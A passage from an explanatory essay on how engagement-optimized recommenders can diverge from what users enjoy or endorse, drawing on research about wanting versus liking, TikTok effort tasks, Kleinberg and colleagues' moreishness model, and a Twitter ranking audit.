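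The last two are absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't exclude them. The first, third and fourth explanations are among the simplest possible, because each can be stated in a line once the behavior is known. The first is the revealed-preference assumption in its purest form. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify when people make mistakes and how large they are, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue this informally and don't prove it. Reversing both the values and the planner in a realistic explanation also gives another of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite.

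People often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share "normative assumptions" about what someone is likely to value and what counts as a mistake, and that they can't have learned these assumptions from behavior alone.

New data can help decide between equally good explanations only if someone also assumes what the data means. An app could ask the person the next morning whether they were glad they stayed up, but its designers would have to trust the answer more than the swipes. That is a reasonable assumption, though people's reports of their values can change with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

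### Two clips with equal clicks

An example with invented numbers shows how a second signal can help. An app shows two clips 1,000 times each, and each gets 200 clicks. The first clip's thumbnail gives people a strong urge to look, but only 40 of those who click enjoy the clip. The second attracts people who have enjoyed similar clips, and 160 of them enjoy this one too.

| | First clip | Second clip |
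|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 200 | 200 |
| People who enjoyed it (unknown to the app) | 40 | 160 |
| Presses of a "show me less" button | 16 | 4 |

A model trained on clicks predicts a 20 percent chance of a click for both clips and ranks them equally. More click data doesn't help, because the prediction is still 20 percent for each clip after a million showings.

Now suppose the app adds the "show me less" button. Its designers assume that one in ten disappointed viewers will press it, and that nobody who enjoyed the clip will. The 16 presses for the first clip then imply 16 ÷ 0.1 = 160 disappointed viewers, and the 4 presses for the second imply 40. The app can estimate that 20 percent of the people who clicked on the first clip enjoyed it, compared with 80 percent for the second. Multiplying the chance of a click by these percentages gives a score of 0.2 × 0.2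 = 0.04 for the first clip and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the second, so the second clip now ranks higher.

The result depends on disappointed viewers of both clips being equally likely to press the button. If 40 percent of the first clip's disappointed viewers pressed it, 16 presses would imply only 16 ÷ 0.4 = 40 disappointed viewers. That is the same number as for the second clip, so the clips would be tied again.

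Milli and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this method on Twitter, where the button was called "See less often". They assumed that users who press the button almost never value the post, whatever they did with it first, and that randomly chosen posts are less valuable on average than posts the algorithm chooses. With these assumptions, their model estimated how strongly other actions indicate that a user values a post. It treated a retweet as stronger evidence than a reply, and a reply as stronger than a click.

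The meaning of "value" in such a model depends on why people press the button. If they press it when a post bores them, the model learns something close to liking. If they also press it on funny posts that keep them up too late, it learns something closer to endorsement.

In the example, the button helps the app estimate how many people enjoyed the first clip, but it doesn't show that wanting made people click. A misleading thumbnail could have produced the same numbers by making people expect something good. The app could learn more by checking whether the same people click on similar thumbnails again. Someone who was only misled should stop after a few disappointments, but on Berridge's account, strong enough wanting can keep a person clicking despite those disappointments.

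## Whether heavy social media use shows sensitized wanting

Someone who keeps clicking despite disappointment might have a sensitized wanting system, but studies of drugs can't show that a feed sensitizes anyone. If feeds work as drugs do, people with a social media problem should want social media more than other people, without liking it more to the same degree. The gap between wanting and liking should also be wider in people with worse problems. A wide gap alone doesn't establish sensitization, because the gap can also widen when liking falls and wanting stays the same.

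Robinson and Berridge argue that addictions can occur without a drug, but their argument doesn't cover social media feeds. They do include compulsive Internet use among the compulsions that some Parkinson's patients develop on dopamine drugs. Wanting can apparently become focused on going online when the dopamine system is overactive. A medicine made it overactive in those patients, but an app may not be able to do the same.

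### What people say about their urges

Questionnaires provide the best evidence for the addiction model. Ihssen and Wadsley (2021), in *A reward and incentive-sensitization perspective on compulsive use of social networking sites*, pooled three online surveys of 358 young adults, mostly students at Durham University. In two of the surveys, 240 people rated their urges to use social media (wanting) and their enjoyment of it (liking). Wanting correlated with problematic use (.63) and with how often people checked (.57), while liking had almost no correlation with either (−.04 and .02). People who said the apps' logos made them want to check also reported more problems (.44).

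This is the pattern the theory predicts, but the questions about wanting and problematic use overlap. Anyone who agrees that they need to check social media before going to bed is likely to agree that they get nervous or restless if they don't check for a while, whatever is happening in their brain. The link between reactions to logos and problematic use nearly disappeared in the later study by Wadsley and Ihssen, which controlled for people's reactions to other apps.

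File and colleagues found in a survey that wanting rose with intensity of use while liking dipped slightly. They measured wanting by asking how much willpower people would need to resist the activity before, during and after it. They didn't ask directly what people want, because a recovering drinker at a party might truthfully say that they don't want a drink and still need a lot of willpower to refuse one.

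Wanting rose most steeply with intensity of use when measured after the activity, by 0.48 standard deviations, about twice the increase beforehand. This is odd, because a cue should trigger the most wanting before the reward arrives. File and colleagues suggest that the wording may be responsible, since only the last question specified how long people would have to hold out (24 hours). Or moderate users may be satisfied after the activity, while heavy users still want more.

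The survey is weaker evidence about feeds than its size suggests. Respondents named 2,770 substances and activities that they had overdone, and the analysis pooled them, so there is no separate result for social media. Wanting before use increased about as steeply for behaviors as for substances, which supports extending the theory from drugs to behaviors in general. But people answered only about things they thought they overdid, so the survey has no casual users for comparison.

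How much willpower people need depends on their self-control as well as the strength of the urge. More impulsive respondents said they would need slightly more willpower. File and colleagues infer that impulsivity leads to stronger wanting, but impulsive people might equally have ordinary urges and more trouble resisting them.

### Working for time on TikTok

*Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?* (Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues) measured how willing people were to work for time on an app, much as researchers measure how hard a rat will work for food. It adapted a task from *A common alteration in effort-based decision-making* (Mehrhof and Nord, 2025).

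Participants first click a mouse as fast as they can, which sets their personal maximum. They then accept or refuse a series of offers, each pairing a reward of two to five points with one of four levels of effort. The easiest level requires clicking at 30 percent of their maximum speed for 8 seconds, and the hardest requires 90 percent for 17 seconds. Participants who refuse an offer wait for the same length of time and get one point. The experimenters told participants that the more points they earned, the more of a later waiting period they would spend on the app rather than reading magazines. In fact, the points did not affect how that period was divided.

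People might accept an offer because they value the points, because they don't mind the clicking, or because they tend to say yes. The researchers separated these with a formula:

Value of the offer = (reward sensitivity × points) − (effort sensitivity × effort²)

Probability of accepting = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(acceptance bias + value of the offer))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone's reward sensitivity and effort sensitivity are both 1. An offer of four points for the second level of effort has a value of 4 − 2² = 0. The person will accept it with a probability of 73 percent if their acceptance bias is 1, and 88 percent if it is 2.

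Gunschera and colleagues used acceptance bias to measure wanting, with some justification, since dopamine affects the willingness to work for rewards. To measure liking, they asked participants how pleasant the app was while they were using it.

In the first experiment, 95 people aged 18 to 27 did the task twice, about a week apart, once for TikTok on their own phones and once for Netflix on a tablet. Each session ended with ten minutes on the app. Netflix is also entertaining, so the comparison was meant to isolate the features that critics of TikTok call addictive, such as its endless, personalized feed.

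Participants were about as willing to work for TikTok as for Netflix, but they enjoyed TikTok less, so the gap between wanting and liking was wider for TikTok. The evidence that the gaps differed was strong, with the data about 145 times more probable if they did than if they didn't. Incentive sensitization, however, would have required participants to want TikTok more than Netflix.

The second experiment, run online, compared 122 TikTok users who had agreed with the statement "I feel addicted to TikTok" with 113 who had disagreed. All were aged 18 to 35. Everyone worked for normal TikTok in one block and for a gray, silent version in the other. They scrolled through each version for 90 seconds before working for it, so they knew what they would get. The gray, silent version tested for another proposed sign of addiction, that people keep working for a reward after it has lost its value.

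It was less pleasant, by about one standard deviation, but people were just as willing to work for it. The table shows the three comparisons of wanting. The last column gives how many times more probable the data are if there is no difference than if there is one.

| Comparison | Difference in wanting (standard deviations) | Support for no difference |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok and Netflix | 0.09 | 2.9 |
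| Normal TikTok and gray, silent TikTok | less than 0.01 | 6.6 |
| People who felt addicted and people who didn't | 0.16 | 1.5 |

The last comparison is the most relevant to the theory, but its evidence is the weakest, since a ratio of 1.5 hardly favors either side. The 95 percent interval for the difference extends to 0.40, apparently in the direction of more wanting among people who felt addicted. Scores on a standard questionnaire on social media addiction give somewhat firmer evidence. They correlated with wanting at only .01 and .04 in the two experiments, and the data were four to five times more probable if there was no relationship than if there was one. The scores were also unrelated to the gap between wanting and liking.

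People who felt addicted liked normal TikTok more than the others did, by 0.41 standard deviations. Their enjoyment also fell further when the app turned gray and silent, and the groups then no longer clearly differed in how much they liked it. Their willingness to work also seemed to fall more, contrary to what the researchers had expected, but the evidence for that difference was negligible.

The absence of extra wanting is a difficulty for incentive sensitization, provided that the task could have detected it. Gunschera and colleagues regard the greater liking as evidence against the theory too, and suggest that these users may be unusually responsive to social media rewards. But greater liking is compatible with the theory, as it was in the Chicago drinkers who developed a disorder.

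### Could the task have detected it?

The gray, silent version of TikTok gives a reason for doubt. Wanting usually follows liking at least loosely, so a large drop in pleasure should make most people somewhat less eager. Sensitized wanting might persist despite the drop, but nearly half of the participants had said they didn't feel addicted. More likely, acceptance bias barely depends on how attractive a particular reward is.

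Mehrhof and Nord's own results fit this explanation. Among 958 people in the UK, those with more apathy or less capacity for pleasure had a lower acceptance bias. In a separate group of 30 who did the task twice, a week apart, the measure was reasonably stable. These results support using acceptance bias to measure someone's general readiness to make an effort, but they don't show that it can detect a stronger pull toward one app.

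The task also gave people other reasons to click, because anyone who refused an offer had to sit idle for just as long and got only one point. The prize was a few minutes on an app that they could open anyway as soon as the session ended, so even someone who wanted it strongly might not have worked hard for it.

Stronger wanting might also have appeared in the formula's other parameters. In Berridge's model, κ multiplies the value of a reward, so a rise in κ could increase reward sensitivity as well as acceptance bias. If dopamine instead makes effort less off-putting, as Salamone's experiments suggest, the change would be in effort sensitivity. The main comparisons between apps and between groups used only acceptance bias.

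In Wadsley and Ihssen's sample, far more people believed they were addicted to social media than had enough symptoms to suggest it. Suppose that one in five of the people who felt addicted to TikTok were sensitized, and that their wanting was one standard deviation higher than everyone else's. The group's average would rise by 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 standard deviations. The experiment was designed to detect a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed one this small.

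Robinson and Berridge usually reply to null results by saying that a laboratory can hide sensitization. That reply is weaker here, because the participants in the second experiment were using their own accounts outside the laboratory and had been scrolling just before the task. Their situation was closer to that of the cocaine users who prepared the drug with their own equipment than to that of someone lying in a bare scanner.

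Cues such as notifications and logos are central to the theory, but Gunschera and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment didn't test reactions to them. Robinson and Berridge expect the cues for other addictions to capture attention as drug cues do. Ihssen and Wadsley cite an experiment by Johannes, Dora and Rusz in which social apps did not capture attention, even though people considered them highly rewarding. That experiment was not a test of people with compulsive use, so the prediction about them remains open.

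### Why the surveys and the task disagree

Each side has criticized the other's method. Gunschera and colleagues argue that when people rate how much they want something, they partly report how much they like it. File and colleagues argue that effort is hard to interpret as a measure of how much people want something like social media. Both criticisms are reasonable, and the results may differ because the methods measure different things.

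The survey asked people to imagine the activity vividly, in the right time and place, which may itself have triggered some wanting. In the effort task, people decided whether to click for points they would exchange later, which is a less emotional decision. If sensitized wanting comes in bursts, the survey was more likely than the task to detect one, or at least a memory of one.

The survey may also have measured how conflicted people feel about their craving. Two people might feel an equally strong pull toward TikTok. One happily scrolls every evening and has never tried to stop, so they may guess that stopping would be easy. The other has deleted and reinstalled the app three times, so they say stopping would take enormous willpower. The effort task could give them the same score, because both would click for more TikTok. Questions about willpower and failed attempts to cut down would give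 them different scores, partly because only one of them wants to resist the craving.

People's beliefs about themselves could have a similar effect. Someone who has read that TikTok is addictive may interpret an ordinary evening of scrolling as a loss of control, and then report strong urges. Their distress is still real. Gunschera and colleagues suggest that addiction questionnaires may measure distress, a sense of lost control or disruption to daily life, any of which could justify help even if the dopamine system hasn't changed.

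### Evidence from the brain

Brain scans might settle whether heavy social media use shows sensitized wanting, but few relevant studies exist. *A Systematic Review of Structural and Functional MRI Studies* calls MRI research on social media addiction scarce, while a review of internet gaming disorder found 44 MRI studies. One group scanned 30 TikTok users and gave them a questionnaire on TikTok addiction, but didn't compare their scores with their brain activity.

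Research on smartphones is more favorable to the addiction model. *Screens and brains* (Wolf, Henemann and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that the brains of people with problematic smartphone use react more strongly to things associated with smartphones. But people also use their phones to take photos, find their way and reach their families, so a strong reaction to a phone may not be a reaction to a social media feed. As with the scans of gamblers, the evidence also doesn't show that phone use caused the stronger reaction.

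Shannon, Montgomery and colleagues (2026), in *Testing dopaminergic markers of problematic social media use using neuromelanin-sensitive MRI*, looked for a more direct sign of dopamine by scanning 72 young adults for neuromelanin, a pigment in dopamine neurons that serves as a rough marker of how the dopamine system is working. Signal strength was not significantly related to problematic social media use (p = 0.65). The researchers were looking for a weaker signal in people with more problems, whereas sensitization theory predicts brief overreactions to cues. A pigment that accumulates slowly might not reveal those, so the result is only mild evidence against the theory.

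A better test would scan people while they saw their own notifications and follow them from before any problem began. There is currently little reason to think most heavy users of feeds are sensitized. A vulnerable minority could be, and these experiments would probably have missed them.

### Equal effort for less enjoyment

The comparison with Netflix matters for training even if nobody in the experiment was sensitized, because it shows that ordinary users' effort doesn't have to follow their pleasure. By the researchers' measure, people were about as willing to work for TikTok as for Netflix, although they enjoyed it less. The size of the gap in enjoyment may be specific to this experiment, since participants had a minute to pick something on Netflix and watched it on a tablet, while TikTok's algorithm chose their videos.

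A system trained only on effort would assign the two equal value, as in the earlier example of two clips with equal clicks. It would do so even if acceptance bias reflects only a general readiness to work, because its log contains the effort but not the reason for it.

So engagement signals can fail to track liking even when no one's wanting is sensitized. If the failure depended on sensitization, it would mostly affect a vulnerable minority, and a company could try to identify those users and treat them differently. If ordinary users also work just as hard for things they enjoy less, the company would have to change what it measures for everyone.

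## How maximizing engagement can leave users worse off

A recommender decides what people see next, so if it is trained on signals that don't track enjoyment, its mistakes shape the behavior used in the next round of training. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan analyze mathematically where this can lead.

A party guest finishes a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing. The host concludes that the guest wants more and refills the bowl. The guest finishes the second bowl too, then goes home wishing they had eaten fewer chips. The host meant well but relied on the revealed-preference assumption, which would probably have done no harm if the bowl had held salad.

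Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform that tries only to make its users better off but can observe only how long they stay. They don't deny that real companies seek profit, but they leave profit out of the model to show that maximizing engagement can harm users even without that motive. A browser plug-in that reordered a feed on the user's behalf would make the same mistake if it could observe only behavior.

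People were inconsistent in this way before feeds existed. *Recommendation and Temptation* cites a study of a DVD rental service in which customers watched films in a different order from the one in which they had added them to their lists.

### How the model works

In the model, a person goes through a feed one item at a time, and their behavior is controlled by two processes that Kleinberg and colleagues call system 1 and system 2, borrowing the labels loosely from psychology. System 1 is impulsive. If an item appeals to it, the person moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. System 2 is reflective and looks ahead. It decides whether to open the app, and whether to stay when an item doesn't appeal to system 1.

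Four numbers describe the situation:

- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the person would still benefit from another. They call this the content's span.
- v is the average value of an item while the person still benefits.
- W is the value of spending the same time on something else, such as sleep.

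A session has a useful part, during which the person still benefits, and sometimes a surplus part after that. In the useful part it doesn't matter which system is in control, because both would continue. After each item, the useful part continues with probability q. If L is its expected length in items, then L = 1 + qL, so L = 1/(1 − q).

Once the person has had enough, they leave immediately if the last item didn't appeal to system 1. If it did, they see another item and are then in the same position again. The expected length of the surplus part, M, is therefore p(1 + M), which gives M = p/(1 − p). Adding the two parts gives the length of the session:

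Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Each item in the useful part brings v and costs W, because the person could have been doing something else. Each surplus item brings nothing and still costs W:

Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, the person doesn't open the app, and the session length is zero.

Suppose q is 0.8, v is 2 and W is 1. The useful part then lasts 5 items on average, and the person gains 5. If p is 0.5, they see 1 surplus item, so the session lasts 6 items and their utility is 4. If p rises to 0.8, they see 4 surplus items, so the session lasts 9 items and their utility falls to 1. The rise in p cuts the person's utility by three-quarters, but the platform sees sessions that are 50% longer and takes this as a sign that people are happier.

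At a p of five-sixths, the person sees 5 surplus items, which cancel the gain. At 0.9, they would see 9 surplus items in a session of 14 and end up 4 worse off than if they had stayed away, so they stay away. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only moreishness, the level that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with a utility of zero. If the platform raises moreishness any further, the average session falls from 10 items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to heavy users suddenly announcing that they are deleting their accounts.

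### Chips and salad

Real content usually varies in several ways at once. Kleinberg and colleagues use the term "content manifold" for the set of combinations of p, q and v that a platform's content can have. The platform can see features such as a video's topic and length, but not p, q or v. When it changes those features, it moves to a different point on the manifold without knowing how p, q and v have changed.

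The next table extends the example to two manifolds. On the first, an item's value stays at 2 no matter how moreish it is. On the second, value rises with moreishness (v = 2 + 0.8p), as it might if funnier clips were both better and harder to stop watching.

| Moreishness (p) | Expected items | Utility if value is fixed | Utility if value rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
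| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 14 if the person came | −4 | −0.4 |

Session lengths are the same on both manifolds, so the platform can't use them to tell which one it is on. Yet raising p from 0 to 0.5 harms users on one manifold and helps them on the other. Some moreishness can therefore benefit users, although on both manifolds a platform that kept maximizing engagement would go well past the level that is best for them.

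A longer span can also lengthen sessions, even without impulsive behavior. Suppose p is 0 and q rises from 0.8 to 0.9, which lengthens sessions from 5 items to 10. If v also rises from 2 to 2.1 because the content has improved, utility rises from 5 to 11. If v falls to 1.3 because someone has spread one short tutorial over a series of videos, utility falls to 3. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when maximizing engagement lowers users' utility, the content it selects must either be more moreish than the best content for users, or have a longer span and a lower value.

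Maximizing engagement works well if none of the content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. For example, the most-viewed calculus tutorial may well be the best one. Kleinberg and colleagues give a limit on how much users can lose in that case. If moreishness (p) never exceeds 0.1, value (v) is always within 0.05 of 2, and the sessions that are best for users last 5 items, users lose at most about 0.7 out of a possible utility of about 5.

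### How a platform could tell the difference

A platform can learn more by counting how many people come as well as how long they stay. Suppose it has 100 users with the same tastes as before. Half of them have an alternative worth 1 per item, and the other half have a better one, worth 1.3. When p is 0.5, everyone gains from visiting, and they see 600 items in total. When p rises to 0.8, the people with better alternatives would lose by visiting, so they leave. The average session rises from 6 items to 9, but the total falls to 450. A company that looked only at average session length would not notice that half its users had left.

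Kleinberg and colleagues treat a suggested break as an item with low moreishness, low value and a long span. The span is long because a break doesn't satisfy anyone's desire for content. They show that a mixed feed behaves like the weighted average of the items in it. Suppose one item in ten becomes a break with no value and no moreishness, which leaves the person's interest in the content unchanged. If p was 0.8, the feed's averages become p = 0.72, q = 0.82 and v = 1.8. The session shortens from 9 items to about 8.1, including breaks, and utility rises from 1 to about 1.9. If p was only 0.5, the same breaks lower utility from 4 to about 3.6, because they mostly interrupt people who still want to watch. If many people leave as soon as a break appears, the content is probably very moreish.

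Autoplay makes people less likely to stop and think. If a platform turned autoplay on and people watched far more celebrity gossip but only slightly more educational science, the platform could infer that the gossip was more moreish. This inference depends on the designers being right about how autoplay affects people.

The platform could also ask people how long they would like to stay. If they want to see 5 items but see 9, the 4 extra items imply a p of 0.8. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimizing unwanted time, because a platform could achieve that if people never opened the app.

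Giving people more control doesn't necessarily help. If each video on a page has a 20 percent chance of tempting system 1, the chance that at least one of five videos tempts it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. But a longer list also contains better options for a person who chooses carefully. In this version of the model, a platform that maximizes engagement usually offers more choices than would be best for the user, but sometimes it offers fewer.

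### Why the best item may be a bad recommendation

Even a platform that knew exactly what was good for people would have to consider what they would actually choose. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, each item has two qualities, its lasting benefit (enrichment) and its immediate appeal (temptation), and people pick the option with the highest score:

Choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

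Suppose λ is 0.4. A documentary with an enrichment of 10 and a temptation of 2 scores 5.2, and a comedy clip with 4 and 8 scores 6.4. The person's alternative, another app with an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 9, scores 5.8. Recommending only the documentary would therefore send them to the other app, where they would gain 1 in enrichment instead of the 4 they would gain if the clip were recommended.

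The night before an exam, the alternative might be studying, with an enrichment of 12 and a temptation of 1. Its score is 5.4, higher than the documentary's but lower than the clip's. The platform should leave the clip out, even though it was the right recommendation on the other evening.

*Recommendation and Temptation* proves that the best strategy is to recommend the available item that would yield the most enrichment, given what the person would then actually choose. It estimates enrichment and temptation by comparing people's ratings with their choices, assuming that people give enrichment more weight when rating than when choosing. On MovieLens, a set of film ratings, a recommender built this way outperformed alternatives that ignored temptation.

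A platform that can't measure benefit may still be able to find beneficial items without losing many users. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* points out that it can show several items at once. The platform can therefore put a few risky items that might be very useful next to popular ones that will hold people's attention.

### What the timing of return visits could reveal

Session length reflects both impulse and benefit, but the two might bring people back at different times. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta (2024) build a method on this idea in *System-2 Recommenders*. They assume that a session driven by impulse makes people more likely to return soon, while a useful one has a weaker but longer-lasting effect on whether they return.

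Their model is a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. The rate at which someone opens the app is a base rate plus two contributions from each past visit:

Rate = μ + sum over past visits of (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

Here s is the time since that visit. The average number of extra visits that visit triggers is α₁ through impulse and α₂ through usefulness. The two effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂, with β₁ larger than β₂.

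The simulations use μ = 0.3, β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. A moreish session (α₁ = 0.4, α₂ = 0.1) and a useful one (α₁ = 0.1, α₂ = 0.4) each trigger half an extra visit on average, so counting returns can't distinguish them. If time is measured in days, the rate immediately afterwards is 2.0 visits a day for the moreish session and 1.1 for the useful one. A day later, the order has reversed, with rates of about 0.37 and 0.45. With enough visits, the platform can estimate the fast and slow effects for each user and rank items only by the slow one.

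Agarwal and colleagues prove that this separation is possible if the platform already has a good description of every item, the person has seen a wide enough variety of content, and what the platform shows doesn't depend on when the person visited before. A real recommender would probably break the last condition, because it updates itself after every visit.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on data generated from their own model. On that data, it achieved the highest possible utility, while a system that optimized for a mixture of impulse and usefulness did much worse whenever the two conflicted. The simulations needed a lot of data. One experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single simulated user. A person who opened an app every half hour for 16 hours a day would need almost 88 years to produce that many sessions. The researchers suggest combining data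 from users who behave alike, which would help if those users also have similar cravings.

The assumption about fading matters most. When β₁ and β₂ were equal in the simulations, the method could no longer distinguish moreish content from useful content. Sensitized wanting would be a bigger problem, because in addiction a cue's pull can last for months or years. If that pull lasted longer than the effect of a useful session, the method would count the craving as usefulness and serve more of what caused it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addiction. They cite evidence that people tend to stay with services that benefit them, and expect the method to point in roughly the right direction on average. That is plausible for most users, but the method would be wrong about those with the most persistent cravings.

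### Users who steer the algorithm

Users can also try to correct the algorithm themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models how much foresight this takes. In the model, a user's system 2 decides whether to accept a recommendation, and system 1 then determines how long the user stays with it.

One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose a calm recommendation keeps them listening for 6 songs, and a recommendation of the singer keeps them listening for 10. An algorithm that maximizes listening will prefer the singer if the person accepts both every time. If they accept the singer less than 60 percent of the time, recommending the singer leads to fewer than 0.6 × 10 = 6 songs on average, and calm music becomes the better choice for the algorithm too.

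Refusing has a cost, because the singer's music is still worth something to them. Suppose that it is worth 8 and calm music is worth 10. Suppose also that most other users like the singer and always accept, so the algorithm recommends the singer by default but recognizes this person as different after one refusal. The person values each later recommendation at γ times the one before, where γ is below 1. Their two options are then worth:

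Always accept the singer = 8/(1 − γ)

Refuse once, then get calm music = 10γ/(1 − γ)

Refusing is better if γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses γ as a horizon of 1/(1 − γ), so the person has to look more than 5 recommendations ahead. If the singer's music were worth 9.5, they would have to look more than 20 ahead. People who don't look that far ahead keep accepting, and the algorithm keeps recommending what holds them longest.

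A small button for showing disinterest makes steering easier because it lets a person show what they prefer without giving up all of the music. Suppose pressing it is a slight nuisance that takes 1 away from the value of the recommendation. The person can press the button and still accept the singer just under 60 percent of the time, so the first recommendation is worth about 0.6 × 8 − 1 = 3.8 instead of nothing. The horizon they need falls from 5 recommendations to 3.1.

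Shirali unrealistically assumes that users know exactly how much each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has an accurate model of how each kind of user behaves. The more serious problem for a disowned craving is the assumption that system 2 decides whether to accept a recommendation. Someone who can't resist the next recommendation can't refuse it to train the algorithm, so the people who most need to steer the algorithm may be the least able to. A setting they could change in advance, when they are calmer, would take less self-control.

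### How far the two systems match wanting and endorsement

Like wanting, System 1 reacts to what is in front of the person, ignores whether they have had enough, and can act against their judgment. The pull of one more item in a moreish feed is much like the brief peaks of desire that *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes.

But the model has no separate term for liking. System 1 continues when an item is appealing or entertaining, and people may find an item entertaining because they enjoy it. Someone who laughs at every clip can have the same p as someone who stopped enjoying them half an hour ago, or someone whose app starts the next video automatically. Because the model uses one number for both wanting and liking, it can't show them diverging, whereas the formula of Zhang and colleagues can.

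The missing term also affects how much harm the model predicts, because without it any pleasure in the surplus items counts for nothing. In the example with a p of 0.8, the person lost 4 on the surplus items and ended with a utility of 1. If each of those items had given pleasure worth 0.5, they would have lost only 2 and ended with 3. If the pleasure had been worth as much as the sleep they missed, they would have lost nothing. Whether enjoyment should count when a person would rather have stopped is a question about values. Kleinberg and colleagues settle it by treating system 2's preferences as the person's actual preferences.

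System 2 is also an imperfect match for endorsement, because it judges whether a session is worth the time, which is closer to considered desire. A person can stay longer than was good for them without objecting to the desire that kept them there, or can reject a craving that takes up only a few minutes. The model would also treat system 2's judgment as valid when it rests on bad reasons, such as a belief that all rest is laziness.

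Another doubtful assumption is that system 2 decides when to open the app. Wanting may prompt users to open it instead, since people who reacted more strongly to app logos also checked social media more often. Users may then keep coming back even when sessions leave them worse off. In the example with a p of 0.9, they would see 14 items and lose 4 each time. The platform would record its longest sessions yet, without the sudden departures that should have warned it. Kleinberg and colleagues partly allow for this when they discuss videos that friends share through other apps, which people may start watching before deciding to visit the platform.

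An older model of drug addiction comes closer on this point. In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2004) propose that drug use among addicts is often a mistake triggered by cues, and that experience makes people more sensitive to those cues. The addicts in their model know this and try to manage it, perhaps by avoiding the places where they used to buy drugs.

Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that in their model, a person's response to a given item never changes with experience. If months of use raised someone's p from 0.5 to 0.8 while the content stayed the same, their sessions would lengthen from 6 items to 9, and the platform might attribute the longer sessions to whatever it had changed most recently. *Balancing Benefits and Risks* (2025) does include learning over time, simulating light and heavy users whose choices interact with a recommender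 that also adapts. However, it attributes overuse to people's difficulty weighing immediate rewards against long-term benefits, which it contrasts with drug addiction.

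## What users say about the content that engagement ranking selects

Mathematical models can show how engagement ranking might leave people worse off, but not how often it does. To measure that, researchers have to ask users about the content or see what they do when given a chance to use an app less. The results can mean different things. The person scrolling at midnight might enjoy the clips less than something else they could watch, or might say that the clips aren't worth showing to them. They might also regret the session the next morning, or have tried to stop, for example by setting a time limit on the app.

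Some of these answers are better evidence of a disowned craving than others. Someone can barely enjoy a thing and still be glad to want it, like the novelist with her difficult draft. A low rating shows that someone doesn't value a clip, but they may have watched it only because it autoplayed. Regret is better evidence because it is a judgment about what the person did, though people also regret sessions they drifted into without a strong urge. Trying to stop and failing is the best evidence of the four, because the person had decided against the behavior and something still moved them to do it.

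### How Twitter users rated their posts

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Twitter's engagement ranking gave people the posts they said they wanted. For the study, 806 American users installed a browser extension in February 2023. The extension collected the first ten posts in each person's engagement-ranked feed and hid them while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts each person followed, which is what Twitter's chronological feed would have shown.

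Participants then saw all of these posts in random order. For each one, they said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. The researchers scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. They also asked how each post made participants feel. The table compares the engagement-ranked feed with the chronological one.

| Measure | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
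| Wanting to see such posts, political posts | −0.18 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by the reader, political posts | +0.37 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies* | +0.24 |

*The question was whether the author expressed hostility toward the other political side.

If the answers about wanting to see posts had a standard deviation of 0.8, a figure invented here to show scale, the result for all posts would be equivalent to 5 answers in 100 moving up from "indifferent" to "yes". The result for political posts would be equivalent to 14 in 100 moving down a step.

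Overall, people slightly preferred the posts that the engagement ranking chose to those in a chronological feed, which is a weak baseline because it sorts posts only by time. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-ranked feed. The ranking therefore increased use but did little to give people more of what they said they wanted.

The audit measured whether people thought posts were worth showing to them. It doesn't show that they enjoyed the engagement-ranked posts less, and they reported feeling happier as well as angrier. The survey had no questions about regret or attempts to stop. Participants who said "no" to a post didn't necessarily crave it, because they read each post for the survey. Someone who dislikes angry political posts may otherwise scroll past them.

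Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed ranked by stated preference, made up of the ten posts each person most wanted to see from a pool of about twenty. Compared with the engagement-ranked feed, these posts made readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious. They were also less partisan and less hostile. However, this was almost entirely because the ranking dropped posts from the reader's political opponents. Readers saw fewer attacks on their own side but about as many on the other side.

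People's stated preferences can also be partisan. Breaking ties in favor of posts without partisan hostility made the feed much less hostile and didn't show people more from their own side. The simulation had only twenty posts to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so it gives a limited idea of what a platform could do with all its posts.

News quality may show a similar mismatch. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from less reliable sources. They rated a feed they had put together for an imaginary user as more satisfying than one that maximized engagement. The researchers excluded people whose engagement matched their stated preferences, so the study can't show how common the mismatch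 is. People may also choose more responsibly for someone else than for themselves.

### Which sessions people regret

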